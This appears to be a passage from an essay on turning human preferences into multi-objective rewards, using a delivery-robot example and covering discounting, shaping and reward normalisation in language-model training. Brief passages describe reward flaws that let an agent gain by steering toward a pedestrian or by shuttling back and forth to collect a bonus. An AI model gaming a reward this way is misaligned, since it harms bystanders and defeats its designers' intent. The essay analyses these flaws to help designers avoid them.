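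The reason is visible in the example. Suppose the operator has called two runs incomparable, and consider three possible explanations:

- The first run leads by 5 on deliveries and trails by 5 on safety. The answer had a chance of 88% and the loss is 0.13.
- The runs are identical on both. The chance was 17% and the loss is 1.74.
- The first run trails by 5 on deliveries and leads by 5 on safety. The chance is again 88% and the loss 0.13.

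The middle explanation lies halfway between the other two, so the loss has a hump and is not convex. Any sensible model has this hump, because it should predict "equally good" for identical runs and "incomparable" for a strong conflict in either direction. An algorithm that starts on the wrong side may settle in a valley that is not the lowest. Drago and colleagues' upper bound on the error of models stuck this way includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable answers and does not shrink with more data. With two objectives, they can find the lowest valley by solving a finite number of convex problems. They leave the question open for three or more.

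The loss's non-convexity may matter less in practice. Bianconi, one of the paper's co-authors, fitted a very similar model ten times to 44,850 simulated answers about a grid world in a thesis summary, *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, and the final losses differed by less than 0.1%. Bianconi also tried giving "incomparable" a constant score, which makes the loss convex. But the resulting model treats incomparability as a tie, cannot locate the conflict, and fitted answers from the fuller model far worse.

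### What the answers cannot separate

Even unlimited answers without weights leave the separate objectives uncertain. Consider a second operator, for whom B leads E by 5 on deliveries but trails by 1 on safety, and whose γ is a third of the first operator's:

| | Lead on deliveries | Lead on safety | Sum | Spread | γ × spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
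| Second operator | 5 | −1 | 4 | 4.24 | 0.71 |

All four scores are the same for both operators, so the two operators give each answer at the same rate. Yet B dominates E for the first operator but not for the second. The same stretch around the average leaves the scores unchanged for every pair of runs, so asking more questions would not tell the operators apart.

With three objectives, the ambiguity remains even if the team knows γ. Leads of 3, 0 and 0 have the same sum and spread as leads of −1, 2 and 2. In the first case, the run is better on one objective and tied on the others. In the second, it is worse on that objective and better on the other two.

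The answers determine the sum of the leads, which is the same in both explanations of each pair. The learned reward therefore always leads to the right policy for equal weights, where "equal" refers to the operator's hidden units. For the robot, equal weights mean k = 2, so the team gets B. An ordinary reward model could have learned this much from the clear preferences alone, since their relative frequency depends only on the sum. The incomparable answers provide the rest of the front, but only imperfectly.

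With two objectives, the team has to pick a value for γ, and Drago and colleagues advise choosing one at least as high as the true value. Any policy that is best under some weighting of the learned rewards is then also best under some weighting of the true utilities. But an overestimate makes the objectives look more alike than they are, which narrows the range of trade-offs the team explores. If the robot's team sets γ at four times its true value, trying every possible weight covers only exchange rates from 1.2 to 3.3. B is best throughout that range, so the team never finds A or D. An underestimate exaggerates the conflict between the objectives, so some weightings would reward near misses. The team also can't tell from the answers which learned objective is deliveries and which is safety, but a person can usually tell by watching the policies.

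For three objectives, the guarantee weakens as the weights move away from equal, and the policies may fall short of the true front by a limited amount. For four or more, it covers only weights close to equal. The formula is also less reliable with many objectives, because a run that is better on all of them, but by very different margins, has a large spread and can be mistaken for a conflict. A team can set γ so that such a run is always more likely to get a clear preference than the answer "incomparable", but only with two or three objectives.

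Drago and colleagues illustrate the difference with 5,000 simulated comparisons in a grid world, setting γ to its true value. With two objectives, reaching a corner and reaching the top row, the learned rewards closely resembled the true ones. When they added a third objective, staying away from obstacles, the learned rewards for the other two included part of the obstacle penalty.

### Conflict, confusion or fatigue

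All of this depends on people saying "incomparable" because their wishes conflict. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that people may also say it because the information is incomplete, the question is ambiguous or they are not thinking clearly, but set these cases aside. They cite psychological research that gives their reading some support. In a 1992 study by Tversky and Shafir, people put off decisions more often when the options conflicted, and in a 2022 study by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, people who were allowed to defer chose more consistently than people who had to choose. But they also cite Dhar's 1997 finding that people defer more when the options are about equally attractive, so some answers of "incomparable" will mean "equally good".

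The model can account for some of the other causes. If a rater gives up on a certain share of questions regardless of which clips they are shown, β captures much of that. Separating β from real conflict requires pairs of clips that differ in the same way but by different amounts. Confusion that grows with the difference between the clips is more harmful, because it follows the same pattern as conflict.

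An interviewer can check with a few extra questions. B is better than E on both objectives, so an operator who calls them incomparable has either overlooked something or cares about another objective. Repeating early questions near the end of the session can reveal fatigue, since tired people give up on pairs they judged earlier. To distinguish "incomparable" from "equally good", the interviewer can improve one option slightly. If A and D were equally good, adding one delivery to A should make the operator prefer it. If the operator still can't choose, the two were incomparable.

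Many projects discard such answers, a practice that Drago and colleagues trace to an influential 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. In the robot example, an operator with no exchange rate in mind can rank only one of the ten pairs of policies, B over E. Discarding the other nine lets the reward model rank A, C and D anywhere, and the designer never learns that there was a trade-off to ask about. Recording the nine as ties is no better, because B would tie with A and A with E, implying that B ties with E, although the operator prefers B. Mu and colleagues use a single label for ties and unclear judgements, which is less harmful in their design because each question states a weighting.

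### Choosing a design

The designs differ mainly in what they ask of the rater:

| Design | What people provide | Answers in the experiments | What the team gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | Demonstrations from each group, then choices | 25 | One policy |
| LEMUR | Choices from each group | 260 to 5,200 per teacher, 200 in the human trial | A set of policies |
| Stated weightings | Choices under many weightings | 3,000 per round | A policy for any weighting |
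| Four answers | One of four labels per pair | 5,000 | The equal-weight policy and part of the front |

Programs gave all of these answers except those in LEMUR's trial with its own researchers, so the numbers are at best a rough guide to how much work people would have to do.

MORAL makes sense when each group can show what it wants (for instance, by steering the robot remotely) and people have time for only a few comparisons. Separate reward models like LEMUR's suit criteria that need different experts. For example, passers-by can judge whether the robot was polite, but a safety engineer may be needed to judge how close it came to an accident. Stated weightings are appropriate if people can name the objectives, and it is better to ask about one objective at a time.

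The four answers are the best choice when raters have an overall impression but cannot say what it consists of, and the team expects only two objectives, or three at most. They also work well alongside the other designs. If raters often answer "incomparable" for pairs such as A and D, the team learns that the raters have more than one objective and can ask what the objectives are. If a sensor can count one of them, such as near misses, measuring it directly takes far fewer answers than learning it.

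## Turning elicited weights into a training reward

Even if the interviews correctly establish that the operator's exchange rate is three deliveries per near miss, an engineer still has to turn that rate into a reward, and ordinary technical choices can change the rate in the process. *Tiered Reward* warns that even a designer who can state every exchange may find it difficult or impossible to write a reward that captures them without knowing the environment.

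### Getting the units right

Interviews often produce weights on scores that run from 0 to 1. The operator who gave safety two thirds of the weight in swing weighting was judging ranges of 9 near misses and 20 deliveries. Dividing each weight by its range gives the value of one unit:

- one delivery: (1/3) ÷ 20 = 0.0167
- one near miss: (2/3) ÷ 9 = 0.0741

The ratio is 4.4, the same k as before, so the reward is 1 per delivery and −4.4 per near miss. Using the raw weights would give −2 per near miss instead. The engineer can ignore where the scales start, because the starting points add the same constant to every policy's score.

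The reward must also count events as the operator did. If a sensor registers "pedestrian within half a metre" at every step, the robot receives the penalty twice for an encounter that lasts two steps. An intended k of 3 then acts like 6, and training produces D instead of B. Applying the penalty only at the first step of each encounter solves this. Some training software also clips every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep learning stable, which turns a k of 5 into a k of 1. Dividing all rewards by 5 beforehand preserves the ratio between them.

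### What discounting does to an exchange rate

The operator judged whole days, so a near miss at nine counted as much as one at five, but most training algorithms discount later rewards. Suppose every trip takes 30 steps, near misses happen at the start, outside the busy depot, and the robot gets credit for the delivery at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the delivery counts for only 0.99³⁰ = 0.74 at the moment of the near miss. The intended k of 3 therefore acts like 3/0.74, or about 4.06, which is just above the threshold between B and D. Training then produces D, which scores 25.9 to B's 25.7, although at the operator's rate B scores 31 and D only 27. Later trips also count for less than earlier ones, but this shrinks both objectives equally if they are spread evenly over the day.

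The size of the error depends on the length of the trip. The same reward has an effective k of 3.3 on a 10-step trip and 5.5 on a 60-step trip. If the harm comes last, the effective k falls below the intended one. For example, if the company credits a delivery when the parcel leaves the depot, and the near misses happen 30 steps later at crowded doorsteps, an intended k of 5 becomes an effective k of 3.7. The operator then gets B instead of D.

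Engineers discount anyway because it helps training. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that deep reinforcement learning is generally much more stable with a discount factor below 1, even if the objective includes no discounting. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that errors in the agent's estimates spread more strongly when the factor is close to 1, and that planning far ahead raises the risk of overfitting. Discounting can also make up for a badly designed reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone found that people who train an agent by hand tend to give too much positive reward. With little discounting, the agent can then earn more reward by going in circles than by finishing the task.

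None of these reasons is about what people want. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that nobody has established fixed discounting as a model of human preferences. Pitis derives a more general rule from seven axioms of rational choice. Under this rule, the discount factor can depend on the state and action, and can exceed 1 as long as future rewards are still discounted in the long run.

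A designer can calculate the smallest discount factor at which a reward still leads to the intended behaviour. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, call this the reward's "subjective discount" and recommend rewards for which it is low. For the robot with k = 3 it is about 0.9905, because below that the effective k exceeds 4. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 lowers the effective k to 3.09 and makes B optimal again, but may make training less stable. Applying the penalty for near misses at the end of the trip keeps the effective k at 3 whatever the discount factor, but the robot then has to remember the near misses and learn which of the 30 steps caused the penalty.

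### Early endings and shaping

Sowerby and colleagues also advise penalising each step instead of rewarding the goal, because agents learn faster that way. If every episode has the same number of steps, a step penalty lowers all policies' scores equally. If episodes can end early, the penalty can make a dangerous policy score higher than a safe one. Suppose each trip is an episode, a near miss subtracts 3 and ends the trip, and each step subtracts 0.15. A clean 30-step trip scores 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, but a near miss on the first step scores −3.15, so the robot can score higher by heading for a nearby pedestrian than by completing the trip cleanly.

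Ending a run early can also make a penalty too large. If a near miss ends the day's run, the robot loses only 3 for one just before closing time, but for one at midday it loses 3 plus all the reward it would have earned that afternoon.

Shaping means adding extra rewards to get training started, like the distance term that guided the simulated arm. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, lists it as a source of misalignment, alongside discounting and trial-and-error design. One kind of shaping is safe. *Reward Engineering*, a set of lecture slides, describes giving each state a potential φ, a number that says how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

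γφ(s′) − φ(s)

In the discounted sum of these terms over a run, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last potentials remain. If the potential is zero at the end of every run, the sum is −φ(start), which is the same for every policy. The shaping then cannot change which policy is best, even if the designer chose φ poorly.

For the robot, without discounting, φ could rise from −0.5 at the start of a trip to 0 at the doorstep. The robot gains 0.5 on the way and loses it when the next address comes up and the distance jumps back up. A plain bonus of 0.5 for progress on each trip is never subtracted, so a delivery is now worth 1.5. An operator's k of 5 then acts like 3.3, and training produces B instead of D. If the robot also loses nothing when it retreats, it can earn the bonus repeatedly by shuttling back and forth.

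The guarantee fails if the engineer leaves γ out of the formula while training with discounting, or if a run that ends early keeps the potential it had reached. It also covers only the best policy, so if training stops before finding that policy, shaping can still affect which policy the team gets.

### Several rewards for a language model

Developers of language models face the same conversion problem when they train a model to be, say, both correct and brief. A popular algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and scores them. It then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. The result, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that answer. When there are several rewards, developers usually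 add them up before this calculation, with weights if they have any.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, show that this can erase differences between answers. Take two answers to one prompt and two rewards, each of which is 0 or 1:

| Totals of the two answers | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
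| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Equal | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Under GRPO, an answer that achieves both goals gets no more credit than one that achieves a single goal. GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group and adds the results. It then normalises the sum over the whole batch of prompts so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

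Liu and colleagues give a second example, which is incorrect. Three answers each earn a total reward of 1, the first two by achieving one goal and the third by achieving the other. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives these answers non-zero advantages. But each answer's two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and the advantages are zero, as under GRPO.

GDPO usually outperformed GRPO in the experiments. A small model learning to call software tools averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and used the right format 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.3%. On mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer, the smallest model solved 29.4% of problems from AIME, a school competition, with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. It also exceeded the limit less often with GDPO. Results for the two larger models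 were mixed, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on several benchmarks.

### Whether the stated weights survive

Separate normalisation has a cost that matters if the weights came from an interview. Dividing each reward by its own spread changes the exchange rate between them. Suppose the robot's engineer gives deliveries a weight of 1 and near misses a weight of 3, and training compares days under different policies as a group:

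| Days in the group | Effective k under GRPO | Effective k under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 2.4 |
| B and D | 3 | 12 |
| A, B, C and D | 3 | 7.1 |

GDPO's rate depends on which days are in the group. With only two days, normalisation makes every difference between them the same size. When the objectives conflict, the day that does better on the objective with the larger weight therefore scores higher, however small its lead on that objective. As a result, D scores higher than B, although the operator prefers B.

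In *BalCapRLa*, an Apple study of image captions, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that GRPO gives any two answers with the same weighted sum the same advantage against the same competitors, while GDPO may give them different advantages. They present this as a weakness of GRPO, because it hides different mixtures of qualities. But if the weights are a person's exchange rates, equal sums mean that the person is indifferent between the answers, so equal advantages are correct. *Decomposer* (2026) warns that rewards with a large spread can dominate GRPO whatever the intended weights. That is a fault if somebody chose the weights without regard to units. If the weights are in the right units, a reward that varies more should have more influence, because the answers differ more in value to the person on that objective.

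GRPO preserves the exchange rate only within a group. Suppose two runs on a quiet route differ by one delivery, and two runs on a busy route differ by one near miss, worth three deliveries. Both pairs get advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, so between routes a near miss counts the same as a delivery, as if k were 1. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, analyse this effect for a single reward that is 0 or 1. They show that GRPO approximately maximises the arcsine of the square root of the success probability, averaged over prompts, instead of the probability itself. An extra percentage point on a prompt that the model solves 2% of the time counts about 3.6 times as much as one on a prompt it solves half the time. This matters when doing better on one prompt means doing worse on another, but a model flexible enough to master every prompt would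 do so under either objective.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would preserve the weights' exchange rate everywhere. Liu and colleagues tried this on the tool-calling task, and the model never learned the format, scoring 0% on it. GDPO's model did better on both format and accuracy, so the failure was due to poor training rather than a necessary tradeoff between the two.

Two other methods try to preserve the weights while keeping training stable. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weighted sum alone and changes only its divisor, using the correlations between rewards so that large-scale rewards do not dominate. Within a group, the exchange rate stays as stated. Their largest coding model passed all the tests on 24.1% of problems in one benchmark, compared with 15.8% for GRPO and 16.2% for GDPO, although fewer of its programs ran without errors than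 GRPO's. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) normalises each reward with a mean and standard deviation measured once and then frozen, because those of the current batch drift during training. Since these constants are fixed, an engineer can allow for them in advance. With the spreads of A to D as constants, a weight of 1.27 on near misses for every 1 on deliveries gives k = 3. But the method also clips extreme values, so beyond some point a worse result is not penalised further.

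### When the easy objective wins

In the mathematics experiments, the models learned to write short answers first. Under both methods, the smallest model met the length limit almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell and only later recovered. Liu and colleagues then tried to prioritize correctness in a larger model by lowering the weight on length from 1. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 hardly changed how many answers exceeded the limit, and only 0.25 had a clear effect. They conclude that models optimize an easy objective almost regardless of its weight.

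Their remedy is to reward brevity only if the answer is correct. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on length now had a steady effect.

This remedy gives correctness priority over brevity instead of setting an exchange rate between them, so no amount of brevity can make up for a wrong answer. Some trade-off remains across answers, because a model could still gain by getting slightly fewer right and keeping more of the right ones short. The equivalent for the robot is to reward the day's deliveries only if there were at most three near misses. A and B then get no reward, and C wins with 36. This suits an operator with a daily cap on near misses, but not one with k = 3.

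*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practitioners' training logs, favours the same remedy. None of the four GDPO variants it reports beat a reward that counted the lesser goals only when the answer was correct. It attributes this to separate normalisation diluting the correctness signal. This is one team's experience, and one of the four runs ran out of memory, so it is weak evidence against GDPO in general.

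### More weight, worse result

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, found a stranger failure when they used a method related to GRPO to train two language models to turn descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Software scored each valid diagram from 0 to 1 on syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description, and gave invalid diagrams −1. The researchers compared a reward that weighted the three qualities equally with rewards that gave one quality 60% of the weight and the other two 20% each.

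For Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), giving syntax 60% of the weight lowered the syntax score to 0.662, from 0.926 with equal weights. Emphasising readability or faithfulness also lowered the score for that objective. For Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters), extra weight on syntax made no significant difference to syntax. Extra weight on readability improved readability but lowered the syntax score.

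Rombach and colleagues suggest that if one score dominates and the four answers in a group barely differ on it, the comparison is mostly noise. They recommend equal weights as the default, but their results give reasons for caution. All the figures above are for models that first learned from example diagrams. When Llama skipped that stage, the syntax-weighted reward led to better syntax than equal weights (0.769 against 0.664), though few diagrams were valid. Each configuration also had only one training run. Two versions of the equal-weight reward, mathematically identical but programmed separately, gave Llama syntax scores of 0.869 and 0.926. That difference passed the study's significance test, which accounts for chance variation in the test questions but not in training. The drop to 0.662 is much larger, but a single run cannot show that the weights caused it.

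### Weights that change during training

Several methods from 2026 adjust the weights during training. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAW* that once a model has mastered an objective, the remaining differences in its score are mostly noise, and that fixed weights keep feeding this noise into training. They weight each reward by its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) over the current batch. Accuracy on tool calling rose only slightly, from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. They tested only two rewards at a time.

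He and colleagues say that users can still set priorities, because the method multiplies its own weights by theirs. But the model trains on the product. If one reward's coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.02 while the other's stays at 0.5, a stated ratio of 3 to 1 in favour of the first becomes roughly 1 to 8. The coefficient also depends on where the scale starts. Across policies A to D, safety has a coefficient of 0.64 when measured from a worst case of 10 near misses and 0.13 when measured from a worst case of 30.

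*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces an objective's weight as its average score approaches the maximum. If s is that average on a scale from 0 to 1, the stated weight w becomes w(1 − s)^g, where a larger g reduces the weight more. If format and correctness have equal stated weights and average scores of 0.9 and 0.4, then with g = 0.75 correctness counts 3.8 times as much as format. Under the stated weights, an answer with an advantage of 1.5 on format and −1 on correctness has a positive total advantage. By the paper's formula, that total becomes negative when g exceeds 0.23, so training with g = 0.75 discourages the answer.

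On four mathematics benchmarks, this method averaged 49.9% accuracy, compared with 47.4% for SAW, 42.6% for GDPO and 33.2% for GRPO. Its answers were longer than GDPO's (856 tokens against 487), so part of the gain came from trading brevity for accuracy. Raising g from 0.75 to 1 increased the correctness reward from 0.533 to 0.540 and lowered the length reward from 0.923 to 0.899. If the stated weights are equal, the total weighted reward was lower at g = 1.

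Whether such a method still optimises what the person stated depends on the weights it ends with. If they return to the stated values and training continues for long enough, the changes affect only the route. The method of Wang and colleagues does not return to them unless all objectives are equally close to their maximum. Leaving normalisation aside, it follows the slope of a different utility function, which minimises the sum of

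w(1 − s)^(g+1)

over the objectives. This is a reasonable function that penalises large shortfalls heavily, but nobody asked the operator about it. Suppose the operator has k = 5, and the scores run over the usual ranges of 20 deliveries and 9 near misses, which makes the weights 20 and 45. With g = 1, B has a total of 9.7, C 12.0, D 20 and A 45. B wins among the five policies, although the operator wants D.

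Weights that change during training are easier to justify if the person stated a target. *What to Edit Next* (2026), on a system that suggests image edits, keeps most weights fixed and adjusts only the length and diversity weights, based on how the current batch compares with set targets. Each adjusted weight is then only a means of reaching its target, like the multiplier that enforces a limit on near misses.

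### Telling a wrong weight from a training failure

When a trained policy disappoints, the team can score it and any other policies it has in two ways, first on the exact reward used in training, including discounting and shaping, and then by the person's stated exchange rate:

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Another policy scores higher on the training reward | Training failed |
| The policy is best on the training reward but not by the stated rate | The conversion changed the exchange rate |
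| The policy is best on both, but the person prefers another | The weight is wrong, or a weighted sum is, or an objective is missing |

The robot that learned D because of discounting belongs in the second row, and Llama's collapse belongs in the first. If we use the average scores and count each invalid diagram as −1, the model trained with 60% of the weight on syntax scores about 0.32 on its own reward, while the model trained with equal weights scores about 0.81 on that same reward. The syntax-weighted reward does not favor the bad diagrams, so changing the weights because of them would be a mistake.

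The length reward that barely responded to changes in its weight may belong in the third row. On AIME, rewarding short answers only when they were correct raised the accuracy of GDPO's model by 4.6 points and put another 12.1% of all its answers over the limit. Under the ordinary weighted sum, that trade is worthwhile only if the weight on length is below 0.38. Weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 should therefore all favour the short answers, and 0.25 should not, which is the pattern that Liu and colleagues observed. The calculation is rough because the benchmark differs from the training problems, but it suggests that the models' behaviour was consistent with the weights, and that the weights overstated how much the researchers cared about length. GRPO's result with the ordinary length reward, 50.2% right and 97.9% within the limit, is worse than GDPO's on both counts, so no choice of weights can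 justify it.

A team that has no other good policy for comparison can repeat the run with a different random seed or start it from a policy trained with other weights. For Llama, the second option would mean training the equal-weight model further with 60% of the weight on syntax. If the score stays at 0.81 or rises, the team can keep the weights and look for the fault in the original run.

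## Why people's answers may not fit any reward

The repairs so far assume that a person's answers come from some reward, which better questions would reveal and better training would optimize. This assumption can fail even when people are patient and honest. They may judge a clip by something other than the rewards in it, they may have had no exchange rate between objectives until someone asked for one, or different people may have exchange rates that no single policy can satisfy.

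### Judging what happened or what was decided

Methods that learn from short clips usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards collected within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best possible ones. If nothing in the environment is random,

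regret = best return from the start − (reward in the clip + best return from its end)

Suppose the robot's operator has k = 3 and watches two clips that begin at the same corner. In the first, the robot hurries to a doorstep and delivers a parcel just as the school next door lets out, so it cannot leave without a near miss. In the second, it waits at the corner until the children have gone, and will deliver the parcel a minute after the clip ends. The rest of the day is the same in both cases, so we can leave it out. The best return from the start is then 1.

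| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best return from its end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurrying | 1 | −3 | 3 |
| Waiting | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model with s = 1, the operator has a 27% chance of choosing the waiting clip if they judge by partial return, and a 95% chance if they judge by regret.

In a random environment, regret compares the average results of actions, so it ignores luck. A robot that cuts through a crowd and happens to hit no one has a high partial return but also a high regret. The two models agree if nothing is random and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. Comparing whole days therefore avoids most of the problem.

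To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a game in which a van earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep and pays for every step. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for tossing a coin. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people actually gave. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well.

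With about 20 to 90 answers, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the partial return model. With 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had also collected extra pairs chosen to improve the partial return model's results. Without those pairs, it produced policies worse than moving at random.

### Mistaking one for the other

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that an algorithm that assumes partial return, when people actually answer by regret, learns the optimal advantage instead of a reward. The optimal advantage is how much each action loses compared with the best one available. In the example, the algorithm learns −3 for hurrying and 0 for waiting, although hurrying earned a reward of 1.

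If the algorithm learns these numbers exactly, training on them still produces the best policy, because the highest possible total is 0 and only the best actions achieve it. Training is also faster, because the agent learns immediately which actions are mistakes. But a team that wanted k does not get it. The −3 depends on that street and that school as well as on the operator, so it may be wrong in another town.

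Small errors can do more damage. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot show whether every step should earn slightly more, because both clips would gain the same amount. If the learned numbers are too high, the agent may go in circles forever to collect them, and if they are too low, it may end the episode as soon as it can. Knox and colleagues compared training on the numbers with taking the highest-rated action in each state. The results differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and this bias predicted which approach would do better in 73 of them. Adding steps with zero reward after the end of an episode reduces the bias. As with step penalties, the problem disappears if every episode has the same length.

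### Teaching people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, work from the other side and try to make people answer as the model assumes. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Participants learned the rewards of a similar delivery game, and the researchers then steered some of them towards one model or the other:

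| Method | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to work it out | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, then switch to another game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

Each comparison is with a control group. The first method is only a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the reward that the team is trying to learn. The last method replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" People who had to apply regret to a new game reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group's answers were already fairly close to what regret predicts.

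Answers that conform better to a preference model can still produce a worse reward. After people learned to judge by partial return, the algorithm did worse with their answers than with the control group's, which the researchers attribute to the information that partial return leaves out. In a version of the game with random events, they tried a question meant to make people take luck into account, but it moved the answers significantly towards regret instead.

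Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express a reward, not the reward itself. Participants in the experiments had a fixed reward to express because they had just learned it. An operator who is still deciding how much a near miss should count has no such fixed reward. If the interviewer tells the operator to count only what happens in the clip, the operator may think they should care less about the children at the school gate, when in fact the algorithm will calculate that danger itself.

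Explaining to an operator how the algorithm will use an answer seems legitimate to me only if the operator can reject the result. A simple check is to show the operator whole days afterwards. If the operator's answers about clips imply a preference for D, but the operator chooses B over D after seeing both days in full, the team should not train on the clips.

### Preferences made up on the spot

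Some psychologists suspect that people often have no true exchange rate between objectives, so the biases in their stated weights may not be errors around one. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between pairs of bets and later to put a price on each bet. One bet in a typical pair had a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and the other had an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, with small losses otherwise. Of 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit such preference reversals but replicated them in 1979.

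A study by Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic (1988) is closer to the robot's problem. One road safety programme would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, and another would leave 570 and cost $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% of people took the safer programme. Other participants saw the same table with one number missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of them gave a number that implied a preference for the safer one. The safer programme costs about $610,000 for each additional casualty avoided, so most people seemed to value avoiding a casualty at more than that when they chose a programme, but at less when they filled in the missing number.

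The robot's operator could do the same. They choose D over B, which implies that k is above 4. The interviewer then asks how many deliveries a policy with five near misses would need to be as good as D. The operator says 42, which implies that k is 3 and B is the better policy. No value of k fits both answers. A Bayesian method would treat the conflict as random noise, but more data would not average it out, because more choices would strengthen the evidence that k is above 4 and more matching questions would strengthen the evidence that it is 3.

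Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often build a preference while answering, based on whatever the question draws their attention to. This need not apply to every preference. Someone who wants more deliveries and fewer near misses should prefer B to E however the interviewer asks. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reported in 1990 that reversals largely disappeared after experimenters exploited participants' inconsistent answers to take their money. It is hard to say whether those participants had discovered what they wanted or just learned to be consistent.

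Decision analysts have largely accepted the evidence and changed their aim. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote in 1993 that an analyst should work like an architect, helping to build a defensible view, rather than like an archaeologist digging up one that already exists. An interviewer working this way would show the robot's operator the two answers side by side, point out that choosing D means giving up 16 deliveries to avoid 4 near misses, ask for reasons, and ask the question again in another form on another day. If the operator settles on an answer and can defend it to the town, that answer is worth training on.

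I find this persuasive as a way of working, but the team can test only whether an answer is stable, not whether it is correct. Two careful interviewers might lead the same operator to different rates, so it would be more honest to report a range along with the method used.

### Preferences as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating preferences as the target. They argue that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about those things and should serve only as proxies for them. They also distinguish judging something good of its kind from preferring it all things considered. An operator might think that D is the better delivery robot but still prefer B because the company needs the money. The operator could give either judgement when asked "Which do you prefer?"

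They propose instead to align AI with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected could agree on. For the robot, one such standard might be that vehicles on the pavement give way to pedestrians, which seems more like a cap or a priority than an exchange rate.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people's preferences change as they interact with the system, so preferences measured at one time may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. If pedestrians get used to jumping out of the robot's way, they may stop minding near misses. A team that measured k again a year later would then get a lower value and train a more reckless robot, which would still satisfy the preferences people reported.

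In their 2026 paper on EARS, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite this criticism and concede that the Bradley-Terry model can be limiting, but still use the model for simulated answers. A better defence is that standards conflict too, and a rule about giving way doesn't determine how slowly the robot should pass a busy café. Somebody still has to set a rate, and people's considered answers are a better source for it than an engineer's guess.

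Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could agree with that, since they still treat preferences as evidence. The remaining disagreement is about when a team may question a consistent answer. Suppose an operator has k = 0.5 because they believe near misses never lead to injuries. A team that treats this preference as the target trains A, while a team that treats it as evidence corrects the belief and asks again.

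### Three people, one robot

Now suppose that three people have perfectly clear exchange rates of 0.5, 1 and 12. Their utilities are:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | **45** | 43.5 | 34.5 | 29.5 |
| k = 1 | 40 | **41** | 33 | 29 |
| k = 12 | −70 | −14 | 0 | **18** |
| Total | 15 | 70.5 | 67.5 | **76.5** |

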